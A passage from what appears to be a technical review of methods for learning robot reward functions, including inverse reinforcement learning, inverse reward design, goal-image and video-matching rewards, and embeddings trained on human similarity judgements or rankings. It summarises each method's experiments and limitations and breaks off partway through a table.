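For example, if the demonstrator moved 0.5 to the right and the updated policy moves 0.2, the reward changes so that the next training step moves the policy closer to 0.5. Because the policy explores while it trains, the reward has to be informative in states the demonstrator never visited. On the point task, the learned reward was a smooth bowl centred on the goal.

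Szot and colleagues then used a simulated seven-joint arm that had to bring its gripper within 10 cm of a target. In the 100 demonstrations, the targets were in a cube with 20 cm sides. For the tests, they enlarged the cube and either trained a new policy on the learned reward or reused the old policy unchanged.

| Side of the target cube | New policy, BC-IRL reward | New policy, AIRL reward | Reused BC-IRL policy | Reused AIRL policy | Reused behaviour-cloning policy |
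|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cm | 100% | 96% | 94% | 89% | 86% |
| 40 cm | 100% | 94% | 70% | 57% | 56% |
| 55 cm | 76% | 34% | 48% | 38% | 35% |

Only about 5% of the largest cube lies inside the training cube, so a success rate of 76% is impressive. But AIRL's reward did no better there than its own reused policy, which again suggests that learning a reward does not guarantee good transfer. The comparison between rewards and policies is also uneven, because the new policies were trained in the new setting and the reused ones were not. AIRL probably did worse partly because it learned slowly. On the point task, tripling the training reduced its final distance from the goal from 0.53 to 0.08, compared with 0.04 for BC-IRL.

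BC-IRL requires a policy-training method that the algorithm can differentiate through, which rules out some popular methods. The tests covered only simulated reaching, where success always means the same thing. They provide good evidence for transfer to new positions but little for transfer to new objects.

*Beyond Pixels* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) deliberately uses shaping to guide the robot in situations the demonstrations don't cover. Its system tracks points on the gripper, the object and the target in five video demonstrations, and expresses their positions relative to the objects. A language model writes a short program that estimates progress from these points, and the program serves as h. The shaping term is added to a separate signal for whether the attempt succeeded, so a poor estimate of progress can slow training without changing the best policy. Because plain shaping terms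 cancel, an attempt that drops the object at the last moment earns almost the same reward as one that never picked it up, so the researchers added milestones that preserve credit for partial progress. On a real arm, the same reward worked without retraining for new positions, camera views and object variants. However, the success signal defines the task, and someone still has to provide it in the new setting.

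Inverse reinforcement learning has also worked outside simulation. In *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation*, Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues (2026) trained a real robot to pick and place objects from visual observations alone. It reached 82% success in under 40 minutes, compared with 12% for behaviour cloning, and experience on one task helped with others. The system learns a reward, a value function and a model of how scenes change, so what carried over may not have been the reward.

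### Adding information about which features matter

More varied demonstrations are expensive, and a sentence from the person may do some of the same work. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, studied a robot arm that carries a mug near a table, a laptop and a person. A list of 19 numbers describes the state. Given an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop" and a demonstration, a language model marks which of the numbers matter. During training, the algorithm adds random noise to each of the others in turn and penalises any change in the reward:

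loss = demonstration loss + λ · Σ |r(s with number j disturbed) − r(s)|

The sum runs over the numbers marked irrelevant, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Deleting those numbers instead worked poorly when the language model made mistakes, because the reward lost information it needed. With the penalty, the method matched or beat a reward model that received the instruction only as an extra input, which needed on average 4.7 times as many demonstrations to perform as well.

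People also leave things out of their instructions. When the instruction was just "Stay away", the language model compared the demonstration with the shortest path to guess what the person was avoiding, and its suggestions included the right answer 76% of the time. With clarified instructions, 71% of the numbers the model marked mattered, up from 53%, but it marked only 88% of the important numbers, down from 91%. Missing an important number could be the worse error, because training then pushes the reward to ignore something the person cares about.

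The method also worked on a real arm, with 1,200 demonstrations by two experts. When the robot chose among recorded trajectories, it lost 45% less true reward than with the instruction-only model. The test preferences and object positions were new, but the objects were the same. A mask can mark the laptop as relevant and the table as irrelevant, but it can't indicate that the person would also want to protect a camera, because none of the 19 numbers describes a camera.

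Stated reasons can play a similar role for rewards learned from comparisons. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, whose colour-swap tests appear above, also used reasons to train a reward on three simulated tasks, then applied it to a fourth. It ranked 66% of pairs correctly, compared with 55% for a model trained without reasons. An accuracy of 66% is still a weak basis for training a policy.

A causal model built from experiments can supply the missing information. *Causal Reward World Models* (Yang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to rewards written by a language model rather than learned from demonstrations. Such rewards can include terms that sound relevant but hurt performance. In one simulated task, a reward for open scissors led the robot to hold them slightly open and collect reward without finishing the task. The researchers trained many policies with different weights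 on the reward terms and recorded how well each policy did. From these data they estimated which terms affect success, and a language model used the result to leave out misleading terms when writing rewards for new tasks. Deliberately changing the weights separates the effects of terms that would otherwise rise and fall together, much as varied dynamics do for demonstrations. The method requires a trusted measure of success on the training tasks, and the terms still have to apply to whatever is in the new scene.

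### Planning cautiously where the candidates disagree

If several rewards fit the data, the robot can keep all of them and avoid actions on which they disagree. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) develops this idea for rewards that a designer writes by hand. In its example, a robot has to reach a target and should prefer dirt paths to grass. The designer tests it on maps with only dirt and grass, and so never thinks to penalise lava. If the robot later meets lava and follows the reward literally, it may go straight across.

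Inverse reward design treats the written reward as evidence about the true one. It assumes that designers tend to choose rewards that produce good behaviour in the training environment. The probability that the true weights are w is then

P(w | written reward) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

Here φ̃ is the average feature list of the behaviour that the written reward produces in training, β reflects how skilled the designer is, and Z(w) corrects for weights that make all behaviour score well. On a map without lava, the lava feature is always zero and its weight has no effect on the fraction, so the robot remains as uncertain about lava as it was at the start. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate the calculation by treating the written reward as a set of demonstrations and running maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning on them, so the same reasoning applies to rewards learned from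 demonstrations.

The robot then samples several candidate weights and picks the trajectory with the best worst-case score. Suppose each dirt square lowers the score by 0.1, and the candidate weights for lava are −5, 0 and 5. One route crosses nine dirt squares, and the other crosses four dirt squares and one lava square.

| Route | Lava weight −5 | Lava weight 0 | Lava weight 5 | Average | Worst case |
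|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around the lava | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Through the lava | −5.4 | −0.4 | 4.6 | −0.4 | −5.4 |

A robot walks into the lava if it maximises the average reward across the candidate reward functions, but goes round it if it maximises the worst-case reward. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), which combines separate rewards written for several environments, plans with the average and acknowledges that this ignores uncertainty about the reward. Combining environments can still narrow the candidates, provided one of the environments contains the feature in question, in this case lava.

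In grid-world tests, the robot entered lava less often when it planned cautiously than when it followed the written reward literally. This held even when the robot had no lava feature and perceived each square as 50 raw numbers. The task became much harder when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, because lava then got one of those three labels. A robot that has to assign each new object to a known category could have the same problem.

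The experiments used simple maps and weighted-sum rewards, and no human designers took part. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that worst-case planning avoids good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold, as readily as bad ones. The clay in the earlier packing example is a good surprise. The demonstrations contain no information about what clay is for, so the rewards that fitted them gave 0, 1 or 2 for a bag with clay in it. The worst case is 0, the same score as for packing the toothbrush, so a cautious robot has no reason to prefer the clay.

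## Rewarding a robot for looking like a goal image or a demonstration

Another option is to show the robot an image or video of success and reward it for making the scene look similar. If the goal were a photograph of the bag with the clay inside, even a cautious robot would be rewarded for packing the clay. The methods below use visual similarity as the score and need little labelling, often a single image or video per task. However, anything that changes how the scene looks can change the score, even if the person doesn't care about it.

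### Distance to a goal image

The simplest version compares the camera image with the goal image pixel by pixel:

r = −Σ (xᵢ − gᵢ)²

Here xᵢ and gᵢ are the brightness of pixel i in the current image and the goal image, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the image has 10,000 pixels, and the clay covers 100 of them and differs in brightness from both the table and the bag by 0.4. While the clay is still on the table, 200 pixels differ from the goal image (100 where the clay is and 100 where it should be), so the reward is −200 × 0.16 = −32. If the robot packs the clay but the room gets brighter, raising every pixel by 0.06, the reward is −10,000 × 0.0036 = −36. The robot scores lower for packing the clay in the brighter room than for leaving it on the table in the original light.

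An embedding can reduce this problem. If φ(x) is the embedding of image x, the reward becomes −|φ(x) − φ(g)|, the negative distance between the embeddings of x and the goal image g. A network trained on varied photographs may give nearly the same embedding in bright and dim light, but the distance may still not fall steadily as the task advances. In *VIP*, Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022) found that the embeddings then available did not produce effective rewards this way, even though they worked well as inputs to a policy.

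### Training the embedding to follow progress

One remedy is to train the embedding on videos of people or robots doing the task. *Temporal cycle-consistency* does this without labels, by finding moments in different videos that correspond. *Temporal Cycle-Consistency Learning* (2019) introduced the method, which works as follows:

1. Take frame t of one video and compare its embedding with that of every frame in a second video. Form a weighted average of the second video's embeddings, where each weight is proportional to exp(−distance²).
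2. Compare this average with every frame of the first video in the same way, which gives each frame a probability.
3. Work out the average frame number m under these probabilities, and adjust the network to reduce (m − t)².

For example, suppose the trip starts from frame 3. If the return trip gives frames 2, 3 and 4 probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, then m is 3 and the penalty is 0. If it gives frames 3 and 7 a probability of 0.5 each, m is 5 and the penalty is 4. Background colour is the same in every frame of a video, so it doesn't help the network return to the starting frame. The network has to rely on things that change as the task advances and that appear in both videos.

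Zakka, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *XIRL*, used this training to transfer a reward from one body to another. They averaged the embeddings of the last frames of all the demonstrations to get a goal g, and set the reward to −|φ(s) − g|²/κ, where κ scales the reward to a convenient range. Their main test was a two-dimensional simulation in which an agent sweeps three pieces of debris into a zone. The agents were three sticks of different lengths and a two-armed gripper. A long stick can sweep up all the debris at once, while the gripper often has to move one piece at a time and takes more than twice as long.

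For each of the four bodies, Zakka and colleagues trained the embedding on 1,000 demonstrations from each of the other three, then trained a policy for the body left out. Policies for the new bodies learned the task much better with this reward than with the other learned rewards tested. They also learned a reward from videos of people pushing an object and used it to train a simulated robot arm, but they did not train a policy on a real robot. The method can be used with a new body, but each new task requires new videos.

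VIP aims to avoid that requirement by training one embedding on a large collection of everyday human video. Let d be the embedding distance from a frame to the last frame of its clip. For each clip, the training loss is

(1 − γ)·d(first frame) + log of the average of exp(1 + γ·d(next frame) − d(current frame))

The second term is small when the distance falls by about 1 at each step. With γ close to 1, a fall from 4 to 3 contributes exp(0) = 1 to the average, while staying at 4 contributes exp(1), about 2.7. The first term stops the network from meeting this condition by placing the start of the clip very far from the end. The learned distance therefore roughly equals the number of steps left.

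The robot's reward is the decrease in distance to the goal image, d(current) − d(next). If the distance goes from 10 to 8 to 3, the robot receives 2 and then 5. Ma and colleagues point out that this equals a small reward for being close to the goal image plus a shaping term of the kind described in the previous section. Using the decrease therefore makes learning easier without changing the best policy. If the embedding places the wrong scene closest to the goal, the best policy will still lead the robot to that scene.

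In a simulated kitchen with 12 tasks, each seen from three cameras, a planner that used the VIP reward succeeded in about 30% of cases, and in 44% when it could try more action sequences. With the other embeddings, more search often made the results worse, because the planner found scenes that scored well without advancing the task. The simulator gave the exact result of each action, so prediction errors did not cause these failures.

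The researchers used the VIP score more cautiously on a real arm. They collected about 20 demonstrations per task and trained a policy to copy them, giving more weight to steps with high scores. R3M is an earlier embedding trained on the same human videos.

| Task | Copying weighted by VIP reward | Plain copying, VIP embedding | Copying weighted by R3M reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close a drawer | 100% | 50% | 80% |
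| Push a bottle | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Place a melon | 60% | 10% | 0% |
| Fold a towel | 90% | 20% | 0% |

Each figure comes from only ten attempts, but the gains over plain copying are large on all four tasks. VIP had not been trained on any robot video, so some of what it learned about progress from videos of people carried over to robots. The weighting applied only to steps a person had already demonstrated, so the policy had less chance to exploit errors in the reward than the planner had.

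### Matching a whole video

A goal image leaves out the steps in between. A demonstration video includes them, but the robot's tenth frame may not correspond to the demonstrator's tenth frame. Optimal transport is a way of pairing them up. Let c(t, t′) be the cost of matching frame t of the robot's video to frame t′ of the demonstration, usually 1 minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings. The coupling μ(t, t′) is a table of how much of frame t goes to frame t′. If both videos have T frames, every row and every column must add up to 1/T, so every frame gets an equal share. The algorithm finds the coupling with the lowest total cost (in practice with an extra term that makes the calculation easier), and the reward for frame t is

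r(t) = −Σ c(t, t′) μ(t, t′)

where the sum runs over all the demonstration's frames.

Suppose the demonstration has three frames: clay on the table, clay held above the bag, and clay in the bag. The robot's scene looks slightly different, so even correctly matched frames differ by 0.1.

| Robot's frame | Demonstration: on the table | Demonstration: above the bag | Demonstration: in the bag |
|---|---|---|---|
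| On the table | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Above the bag | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| In the bag | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

An attempt that goes through the three stages in order gets the coupling with 1/3 in each cell of the diagonal. Each frame then earns −0.1/3, and the total is −0.1. Other attempts score as follows:

| Attempt | Robot's three frames | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Packs the clay | Table, above, bag | −0.10 |
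| Unpacks the clay | Bag, above, table | −0.10 |
| Waits, lifts the clay, never lowers it | Table, table, above | −0.37 |
| Never moves | Table, table, table | −0.53 |

The reward correctly penalises doing nothing, since some of the robot's frames must be matched to the later stages. But packing and unpacking get the same score, because the coupling ignores the order of the frames. Huey, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video*, show this with a small grid where an agent that goes round the wrong way earns the same reward as one that goes round correctly.

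The penalty for missing a single frame also shrinks as the video gets longer. *See to Touch* (2023), which uses this reward to train a robot hand, notes that an attempt one frame behind the demonstration loses very little reward, because neighbouring frames look alike. This tolerance is useful when the robot is merely slow. But if the robot matches 99 of a demonstration's 100 frames exactly, a cost of 0.5 on the remaining frame lowers the total reward by at most 0.005, even if that is the frame in which the clay goes into the bag.

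The method can nevertheless work very well when the scene and the robot stay the same. *Watch and Match* (Haldar, Mathur and colleagues, 2022) combined it with behaviour cloning and averaged 90.1% success on 14 real tasks, using one demonstration and an hour of practice for each. *Teach a Robot to FISH* (2023) reports learning from a minute of demonstrations. *Flow-Matched Motion Priors* (2026) still uses the approach to build a reward for body movement. *What Matters to You?* (2023) also matches each attempt to the closest available demonstration, but retrains the embedding on human comparisons.

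Huey and colleagues replaced the coupling with a score for covering the demonstration's frames in the right order. Let P(t, j) measure, from 0 to 1, how closely the robot's frame t matches demonstration frame j. The coverage of the first j frames at time t is the larger of two numbers: their coverage at time t − 1, and the coverage of the first j − 1 frames at time t multiplied by P(t, j). The first number keeps credit already earned, and the second gives new credit for frame j only to the extent that the robot has covered the frames before it. The reward at time t is the coverage of all frames but the last, multiplied by the match with the last frame, so the robot has to finish the earlier steps and then keep matching the last frame.

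Huey and colleagues tested this on ten simulated tasks with demonstrations that ran at normal speed for the first fifth and then five to ten times faster. Policies trained on the new reward averaged 0.50 of the expert's return, compared with 0.04 for plain optimal transport and 0.11 for a version that keeps the frames roughly in step. When the policies failed, they often followed the general motion but missed details such as lining up the gripper with the object. The researchers suspect this is because of the embedding, which seems to respond more to the arm than to small objects. All the methods did badly on a task that involved pushing a small object.

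### Scoring against words or another video

A person may find it easier to describe the goal than to photograph it. CLIP, a network trained on captioned images, maps images and text into the same embedding space, so the reward can be the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the camera image and a sentence describing the goal. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reported that this reward was enough to learn most of the tasks tested, and that larger CLIP models gave much better rewards.

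*Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023) found, for tasks on a phone screen, that changing the wording of the text template could have a large effect on the trained policies. The researchers suspect that describing the finished state works better than using a verb such as "open", because captions usually describe what a picture shows. For a robot, "clay inside a bag" might therefore be a better prompt than "pack the clay".

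The background can also affect a CLIP score. *Language Reward Modulation for Pretraining Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a version that subtracts it:

r = (F(now) − F(start)) · (L(instruction) − L(opposite instruction))

F and L are the image and text embeddings. For packing, the opposite instruction would be to take the clay out of the bag. Subtracting roughly cancels whatever the two images share and whatever the two sentences share. This should help when the table or wallpaper is new, though the difference still includes the arm's movement.

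Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) extended VIP to text in *LIV*. They trained LIV on about 90,000 clips of people working in kitchens, each with a short description. They used VIP's loss plus a second term that pulls the last frame of a clip towards its description and away from the descriptions of other clips. The distance to the goal still indicated progress on robot videos that were not in the training data.

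Planning with the score was much harder. Without any data from the new setting, planning with LIV's reward succeeded 1.3% of the time in a simulated kitchen and 29.7% in a second simulated environment, compared with 0% and 18.2% for CLIP. After fine-tuning on data from those environments, LIV reached 20.0% and 55.2%. CLIP fine-tuned with its own training objective reached only 3.2% and 30.7%, probably because that objective matches only the last frame to the text. A text score that works on ordinary photographs may therefore need data from the new setting before a robot can plan with it, which reduces the labour saved.

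*RoboCLIP* (2023) turns the video of a whole attempt into one embedding and measures its similarity to a demonstration or a description. This avoids matching individual frames, but a single number for the whole attempt can make it unclear which step went wrong. In Huey and colleagues' tests with uneven demonstrations, RoboCLIP failed on all ten tasks.

### Learning whether two videos show the same task

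The methods so far rely on an embedding in which similar tasks happen to lie close together. Chen, Nair and Finn (2021), in *Learning Generalizable Robotic Reward Functions from "In-The-Wild" Human Videos*, trained a classifier to answer the question directly. Their Domain-agnostic Video Discriminator (DVD) takes two videos and outputs the probability that they show the same task. In each training step it receives a video, a second video of the same task and a third of a different task, and the loss is

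−log R(same task) − log(1 − R(different task))

If DVD gives the matching pair a score of 0.8 and the other pair 0.3, the loss is 0.22 + 0.36 = 0.58.

Most of the videos came from Something-Something, a public collection in which people perform 174 basic actions with various objects. For the simulated tests, the researchers added 120 robot demonstrations of each of three tasks, all from one environment. About half the videos in each training step showed a robot, so the far more numerous human videos did not dominate training. Some pairs combined a video of a human hand in one room with a video of a robot arm in another, so the classifier had to learn what the actions in the two videos had in common.

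To use DVD, a person supplies one video of a human doing the task. The robot plans with a second network that predicts what the camera would show, and DVD scores each predicted video against the human one.

Chen and colleagues first tested familiar tasks in three altered versions of the simulated environment. One had new colours, the second also had a new camera position, and the hardest added a new layout to both changes. Adding human videos to the training data raised the success rate by about 20 percentage points on average compared with using robot videos alone. The human videos helped even when most of them showed unrelated actions. The researchers then tested tasks missing from the classifier's training data, and moved to a real robot after replacing its filing cabinet with a toy kitchen.

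| DVD's training data | Simulation, unseen tasks | Real robot, new scene, familiar task | Real robot, new scene, unseen task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random actions) | 20% | 5 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Robot videos only | 33% | 5 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Robot videos and 2 or 3 human tasks | 42% | 7 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Robot videos and 6 human tasks | 44% | 13 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Robot videos and 9 human tasks | 55% | 9 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
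| Robot videos and 12 human tasks | 46% | 10 of 20 | 9 of 20 |

DVD trained only on robot videos did no better than random actions on the familiar task in the new real scene. Adding human videos improved its performance in every case, although 20 trials are too few to tell whether videos of six human tasks are better than videos of nine or twelve. In simulation, the robot-only version closed the drawer 67% of the time but turned the tap only 1% of the time. Chen and colleagues think it was moving the arm to the same area whatever the video showed.

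The results have two limits. The video encoder had been trained on the whole Something-Something collection, so the "unseen" tasks were new to the classifier but not necessarily to the encoder. The researchers also trained the video-prediction network on data from each simulated test environment, so the robot still had to learn how each environment behaved, even though the reward transferred.

The labels also determine which videos DVD treats as showing the same task. Something-Something's labels name an action but not a specific object, as in "Closing something". This helps when the robot has to close an unfamiliar door, but it is a poor basis for choosing between clay and a toothbrush, since putting either one in the bag counts as the same action.

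The main attraction of these methods is that their training data is easy to get. A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab calls it daunting to annotate a reward at every time step for every task a robot might do. Many human videos with activity labels already exist, and DVD lost only a little accuracy when Chen and colleagues cut the robot demonstrations from 120 to 20 per task.

### Where resemblance and the task part

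A change of camera or background is the most obvious problem, and training only partly solves it. For 8 of the 12 kitchen tasks, VIP's reward closely followed a hand-written one from at least one of the three cameras. In a new room, nobody would know in advance whether the camera was in a position where the reward worked well. The goal images in that test also came from the same viewpoints as the robot's own images, and a photograph from someone else's kitchen would be harder to use as a goal.

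Methods that match every frame of a demonstration have trouble when the robot's body differs from the demonstrator's. Zakka and colleagues use the example of putting five pens in a cup. A person can scoop up all five, while a two-fingered gripper may have to carry them one at a time. The gripper can never reproduce the frame with five pens in a hand. Huey and colleagues acknowledge that their ordered reward fails if the demonstration includes a step the robot cannot perform. A reward based only on the end state avoids this problem, provided the embedding doesn't depend on whose hand is in the picture.

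Some tasks also require a step away from the goal. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, a survey by Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), gives the example of pulling back to get a better grip, which can count as lost progress when progress is measured by distance to the goal. Suppose the distance goes 10, 8, 9, 3, 0, rising from 8 to 9 when the robot lets go of the clay to grasp it again. The VIP-style rewards are 2, −1, 6 and 3, which add up to 10, the same as for a direct route. A robot that plans to the end would therefore accept the detour, but one that looks only one step ahead would avoid it.

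The same sensitivity can be helpful. In one video, a robot lifted a hat higher than it needed to, and LIV's distance to the goal rose midway through, which correctly indicated a flaw. But the same lift would have been right if there had been an obstacle to clear, and distance to the goal alone doesn't distinguish the two cases.

Small details may be the hardest problem, because a single embedding summarises the whole image. Suppose a network averages its features over a 7-by-7 grid and the clay affects only one cell. The clay then accounts for about 2% of the average, while the arm may affect ten cells or more. Liang, Lin and colleagues note that some newer methods track the outlines of individual objects, so the score responds to changes that a whole-image similarity averages away. They also found that many current reward models, including networks trained to predict progress, have trouble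 when an object is put in the wrong place, because this looks like progress unless the model checks the destination against the instruction.

### A goal image made for the new scene

Many of these problems arise because the goal image comes from a different scene. *RoboScape-R* (Tang, Shang and colleagues, 2025) generates a goal image for the current scene. Its world model, a network that predicts future video, generates a video of the task being completed from the first camera image and a written instruction. The first frame that the model classifies as finished becomes the goal. The robot earns a reward for visual similarity to that frame, plus 1 when the model classifies the task as complete. The table, camera and robot in the goal image should then match those in the current scene.

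Tang and colleagues compared four rewards on simulated tasks such as picking up a vegetable and putting it on a plate:

- The rule-based reward is a hand-written formula that reads the true positions of objects from the simulator.
- The embedding-based reward is a small network fitted to hand-made reward labels, with the world model's internal embedding as its input.
- The proxy reward is a separate network that scores the camera images.
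- The world-model reward is the similarity to the generated goal, with the bonus for completion.

On a successful attempt in an unfamiliar scene, the rule-based and world-model rewards worked well, the embedding-based reward did worse, and the proxy did worst. The world-model reward was mostly a similarity to a goal image, and the embedding-based reward did not measure distance to a goal, so the result is not evidence against visual similarity.

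The evidence for the reward itself is thin because the comparison shows scores for only one attempt. Tang and colleagues also trained policies and tested them on an instruction to put garlic on a plate. Only the policy trained in the world model succeeded. The policy trained on the rule-based reward sometimes failed to lower the gripper and release the object, even though its reward remained accurate in new scenes. The researchers attribute the difference to the variety of scenes the world model could simulate during training, so the result is weak evidence about which reward is better. It is also unclear how new the garlic was, because they describe the unfamiliar scenes both as containing unseen objects and as new combinations of familiar ones.

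A generated goal image also depends on how the world model interprets the instruction. If the instruction is "pack for art class" rather than "put the clay in the bag", the model has to infer which object to pack. If it generated a picture of the toothbrush in the bag, the robot would earn a high reward for packing the toothbrush.

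## Letting people define which behaviours count as similar

Researchers can make an embedding reflect what people care about by asking them which behaviours are alike and training it on their answers. Suppose a robot carries a mug across a table twice, once from the left and once from the right, keeping it low and well away from a laptop both times. The two videos look different, but someone worried about spills would call the behaviours alike. If a third attempt follows nearly the same path as the first but passes over the laptop, that person would call it different from the first.

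### Picking the two most alike out of three

Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SIRL*, show a person three trajectories and ask which two are most alike. A network φ turns each trajectory into a short list of numbers (six in their experiments), and the distance between two trajectories is d(ξ₁, ξ₂) = |φ(ξ₁) − φ(ξ₂)|². If the person picks A and B and leaves out N, the loss is

max(d(A, B) − d(A, N) + α, 0) + max(d(B, A) − d(B, N) + α, 0)

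The loss reaches zero once A and B are closer to each other than either is to N, by at least the margin α. Suppose φ maps each trajectory to one number, α is 1, and A, B and N start at 0, 2 and −1. The squared distances are 4 between A and B, 1 between A and N, and 9 between B and N, so the loss is (4 − 1 + 1) + 0 = 4. Moving A to 1 changes its squared distances from B and N to 1 and 4, and the loss falls to 0.

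People judge which attempt is better only in a second stage, where the embedding stays fixed and a small network on top of it learns one person's reward from ordinary comparisons. The hope is that the same features matter across people and occasions, and that only the way they are combined changes. For example, height above the table matters both on a day when someone may want a favourite mug carried low in case it slips, and on a day when they may want more clearance because steam from a meal obscures the robot's view.

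Bobu and colleagues tested this on a small grid world and on a simulated arm. Each arm trajectory was a list of 2,037 numbers, but the simulated person cared about only four features: height above the table, how upright the cup was, and the distances to a laptop and to a human. The person answered each query by computing these features and picking the closest pair. The comparison methods were:

- an autoencoder, which compresses trajectories and reconstructs them without any human input;
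- networks trained on the preferences of 10 or 50 simulated people at once;
- a network trained on the preferences of one simulated person who weighted every feature equally;
- an untrained network with random weights.

With 1,000 queries, SIRL's embedding predicted the true features best in both environments. Rewards built on it also had the highest pairwise accuracy, averaged over 20 new preferences. With only 100 queries on the arm, SIRL did no better than chance unless it started from the autoencoder. More surprisingly, the untrained network often beat the ones trained on preferences. Bobu and colleagues suspect that preference training picks up features that merely correlate with the answers, and that a network with the wrong features is a worse starting point than an untrained one.

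They then recruited ten people, most with a technical background. Each answered 100 similarity queries, then 100 preference queries for a scenario such as smoke in the kitchen, which made it better for the robot to stay high above the table. An embedding trained on everyone's similarity answers predicted the relevant features about twice as well as an untrained one and gave more accurate rewards (p = 0.025). The advantage remained when they left out the similarity answers of the person whose reward they were testing (p = 0.043).

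The gain was much smaller than in simulation. The study also used only two features, height and distance to the laptop, and the researchers described both to the participants beforehand. So it doesn't show that similarity queries can uncover features nobody has named, which is the main reason to use them instead of a list of features. Some participants struggled to trade off even two features, and some found that their answers changed with the viewing angle.

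### Ranking videos to retrain a visual embedding

*What Matters to You?* introduced a related method for video, Representation-Aligned Preference-based Learning (RAPL). The person ranks three videos from best to worst. Training treats the best video, i, as a reference point and interprets the ranking as a judgement that the second-best, j, is more like it than the worst, k:

P(j is closer to i than k is) = exp(−d(i, j)) / (exp(−d(i, j)) + exp(−d(i, k)))

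Here d is the optimal-transport cost of pairing the frames of two videos. If both distances start at 2, the probability is 0.5, and it rises to 0.88 if training changes them to 1 and 3. The retrained embedding is then used to compute the frame-matching reward from the previous section, with ten expert demonstrations as the target.

Unlike SIRL, RAPL counts two attempts as similar if the person likes them about equally, however different they look. This focuses the person's answers on one preference, but the embedding may lose information that their next preference depends on.

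The first tests used a two-dimensional simulation with two tasks. In the avoiding task, an agent pushes an object to a goal while keeping out of an off-limits zone. In the grouping task, it has to push two objects to the goal together instead of one at a time. The simulated person's reward for avoiding was

R = −(distance from object to goal) − 2 if the object is too close to the zone

RAPL learned from 150 ranked triplets. The main baseline, temporal cycle-consistency, was trained on 500 demonstrations and used a reward based on distance to a goal image. That reward rose as the object approached the goal even when the agent moved through the forbidden zone, because the scene ends up looking the same either way. Policies trained with RAPL succeeded about 80% of the time on the avoidance task and 60% on the grouping task, about as often as policies trained on the true reward.

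The difference was larger for a simulated robot arm doing the grouping task. RAPL succeeded about 70% of the time, again close to the result with the true reward, while no other method got much above 10%. Several of the other methods used the same frame-matching reward with different embeddings, so the retrained embedding must account for most of the gain. Another method predicted the reward directly from the same 150 triplets, and its output depended heavily on the arm and the background. RAPL still worked with fewer answers, succeeding about 65% of the time with 100 triplets, 58% with 50 and 45% with 25. In a cluttered version of the task, where the person wanted rectangular blocks pushed together and didn't care about colour, RAPL succeeded about 65% of the time and the other methods again stayed near 10%.

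The reward also carried over to other bodies when the task stayed the same. The researchers trained it on videos of a short stick, then used it to train a medium stick to group objects. Success rose from about 60% to 80%, presumably because a longer stick can hold the objects together more easily. A reward trained on videos of a Franka arm worked about as well as the true reward on a Kuka arm, where the competing methods barely succeeded. The average rank correlation between the learned and true rewards fell from 0.59 on the Franka to 0.47 on the Kuka, but this was still enough to train a policy.

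These figures probably overstate the method's performance somewhat, because the simulated person ranked videos using the true reward. The researchers also chose videos whose true rewards were spread roughly evenly, which nobody could do for a real user whose reward is still unknown.

### Twenty rankings from a real user

Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, moved RAPL to a real arm and real rankings. They report that collecting 200 rankings for one task takes about a day, so they used the learned reward to produce most of them:

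1. They trained a policy to copy 100 demonstrations that did the task in various ways, some of which the user disliked.
2. The user ranked 20 sets of videos of this policy, and RAPL learned a reward from the rankings.
3. The reward ranked further attempts to give 200 synthetic rankings.
4. They fine-tuned the policy on the synthetic rankings with direct preference optimisation, which makes preferred actions more likely and the others less likely without a separate reinforcement learning stage.

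The user wanted the robot to lift a cup by its handle, hold a bag of chips by the edge, and pick up a fork by its handle and place it gently in a bowl. Each score below is the share of 15 test set-ups in which the user approved of the robot's behaviour.

| Source of the rankings used for fine-tuning | Cup | Fork | Bag of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| RAPL, from 20 real rankings | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
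| Direct reward prediction, from 20 real rankings | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Direct reward prediction, from 60 real rankings | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 100 rankings made by hand | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

RAPL averages 0.67 over the three tasks, the same as the hand-made rankings, with a fifth of the labelling. With 15 set-ups per task, a difference of 0.1 is only one or two attempts, so its apparent wins over hand labelling on the cup and the bag mean little. Its advantage over direct prediction from the same 20 rankings is much more convincing. This is good evidence that RAPL can work with real answers, but the robot handled the same kinds of object in training and testing, in different positions.

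### When a feature matters more than it did before

The objects can also stay the same while their condition changes. Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, use the example of a robot working near a stove. The robot can pass straight over the stove when it is off, but should keep further away as it heats up. The person values safety just as much in both cases, but a distance that was safe when the stove was off may not be safe when it is hot.

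Their method gives each feature a calibrated version that depends on the rest of the state, and then combines the calibrated features with fixed weights:

R(s) = θ₁φ′₁(φ₁(s), s) + θ₂φ′₂(φ₂(s), s) + …

Here φ₁ might be the distance to the stove and φ′₁ a number from 0 to 1 for how well the robot respects that feature under current conditions. For their simulated person, φ′ was always 1 with the stove off. With heat c above 0 and distance φ, both scaled to run from 0 to 1, it was (φ + 1)² + 2(c − 1)² − 3, cut off at 0 and 1. This gives the following values:

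| Stove heat | Distance 0.5 | Distance 0.8 | Distance 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (off) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
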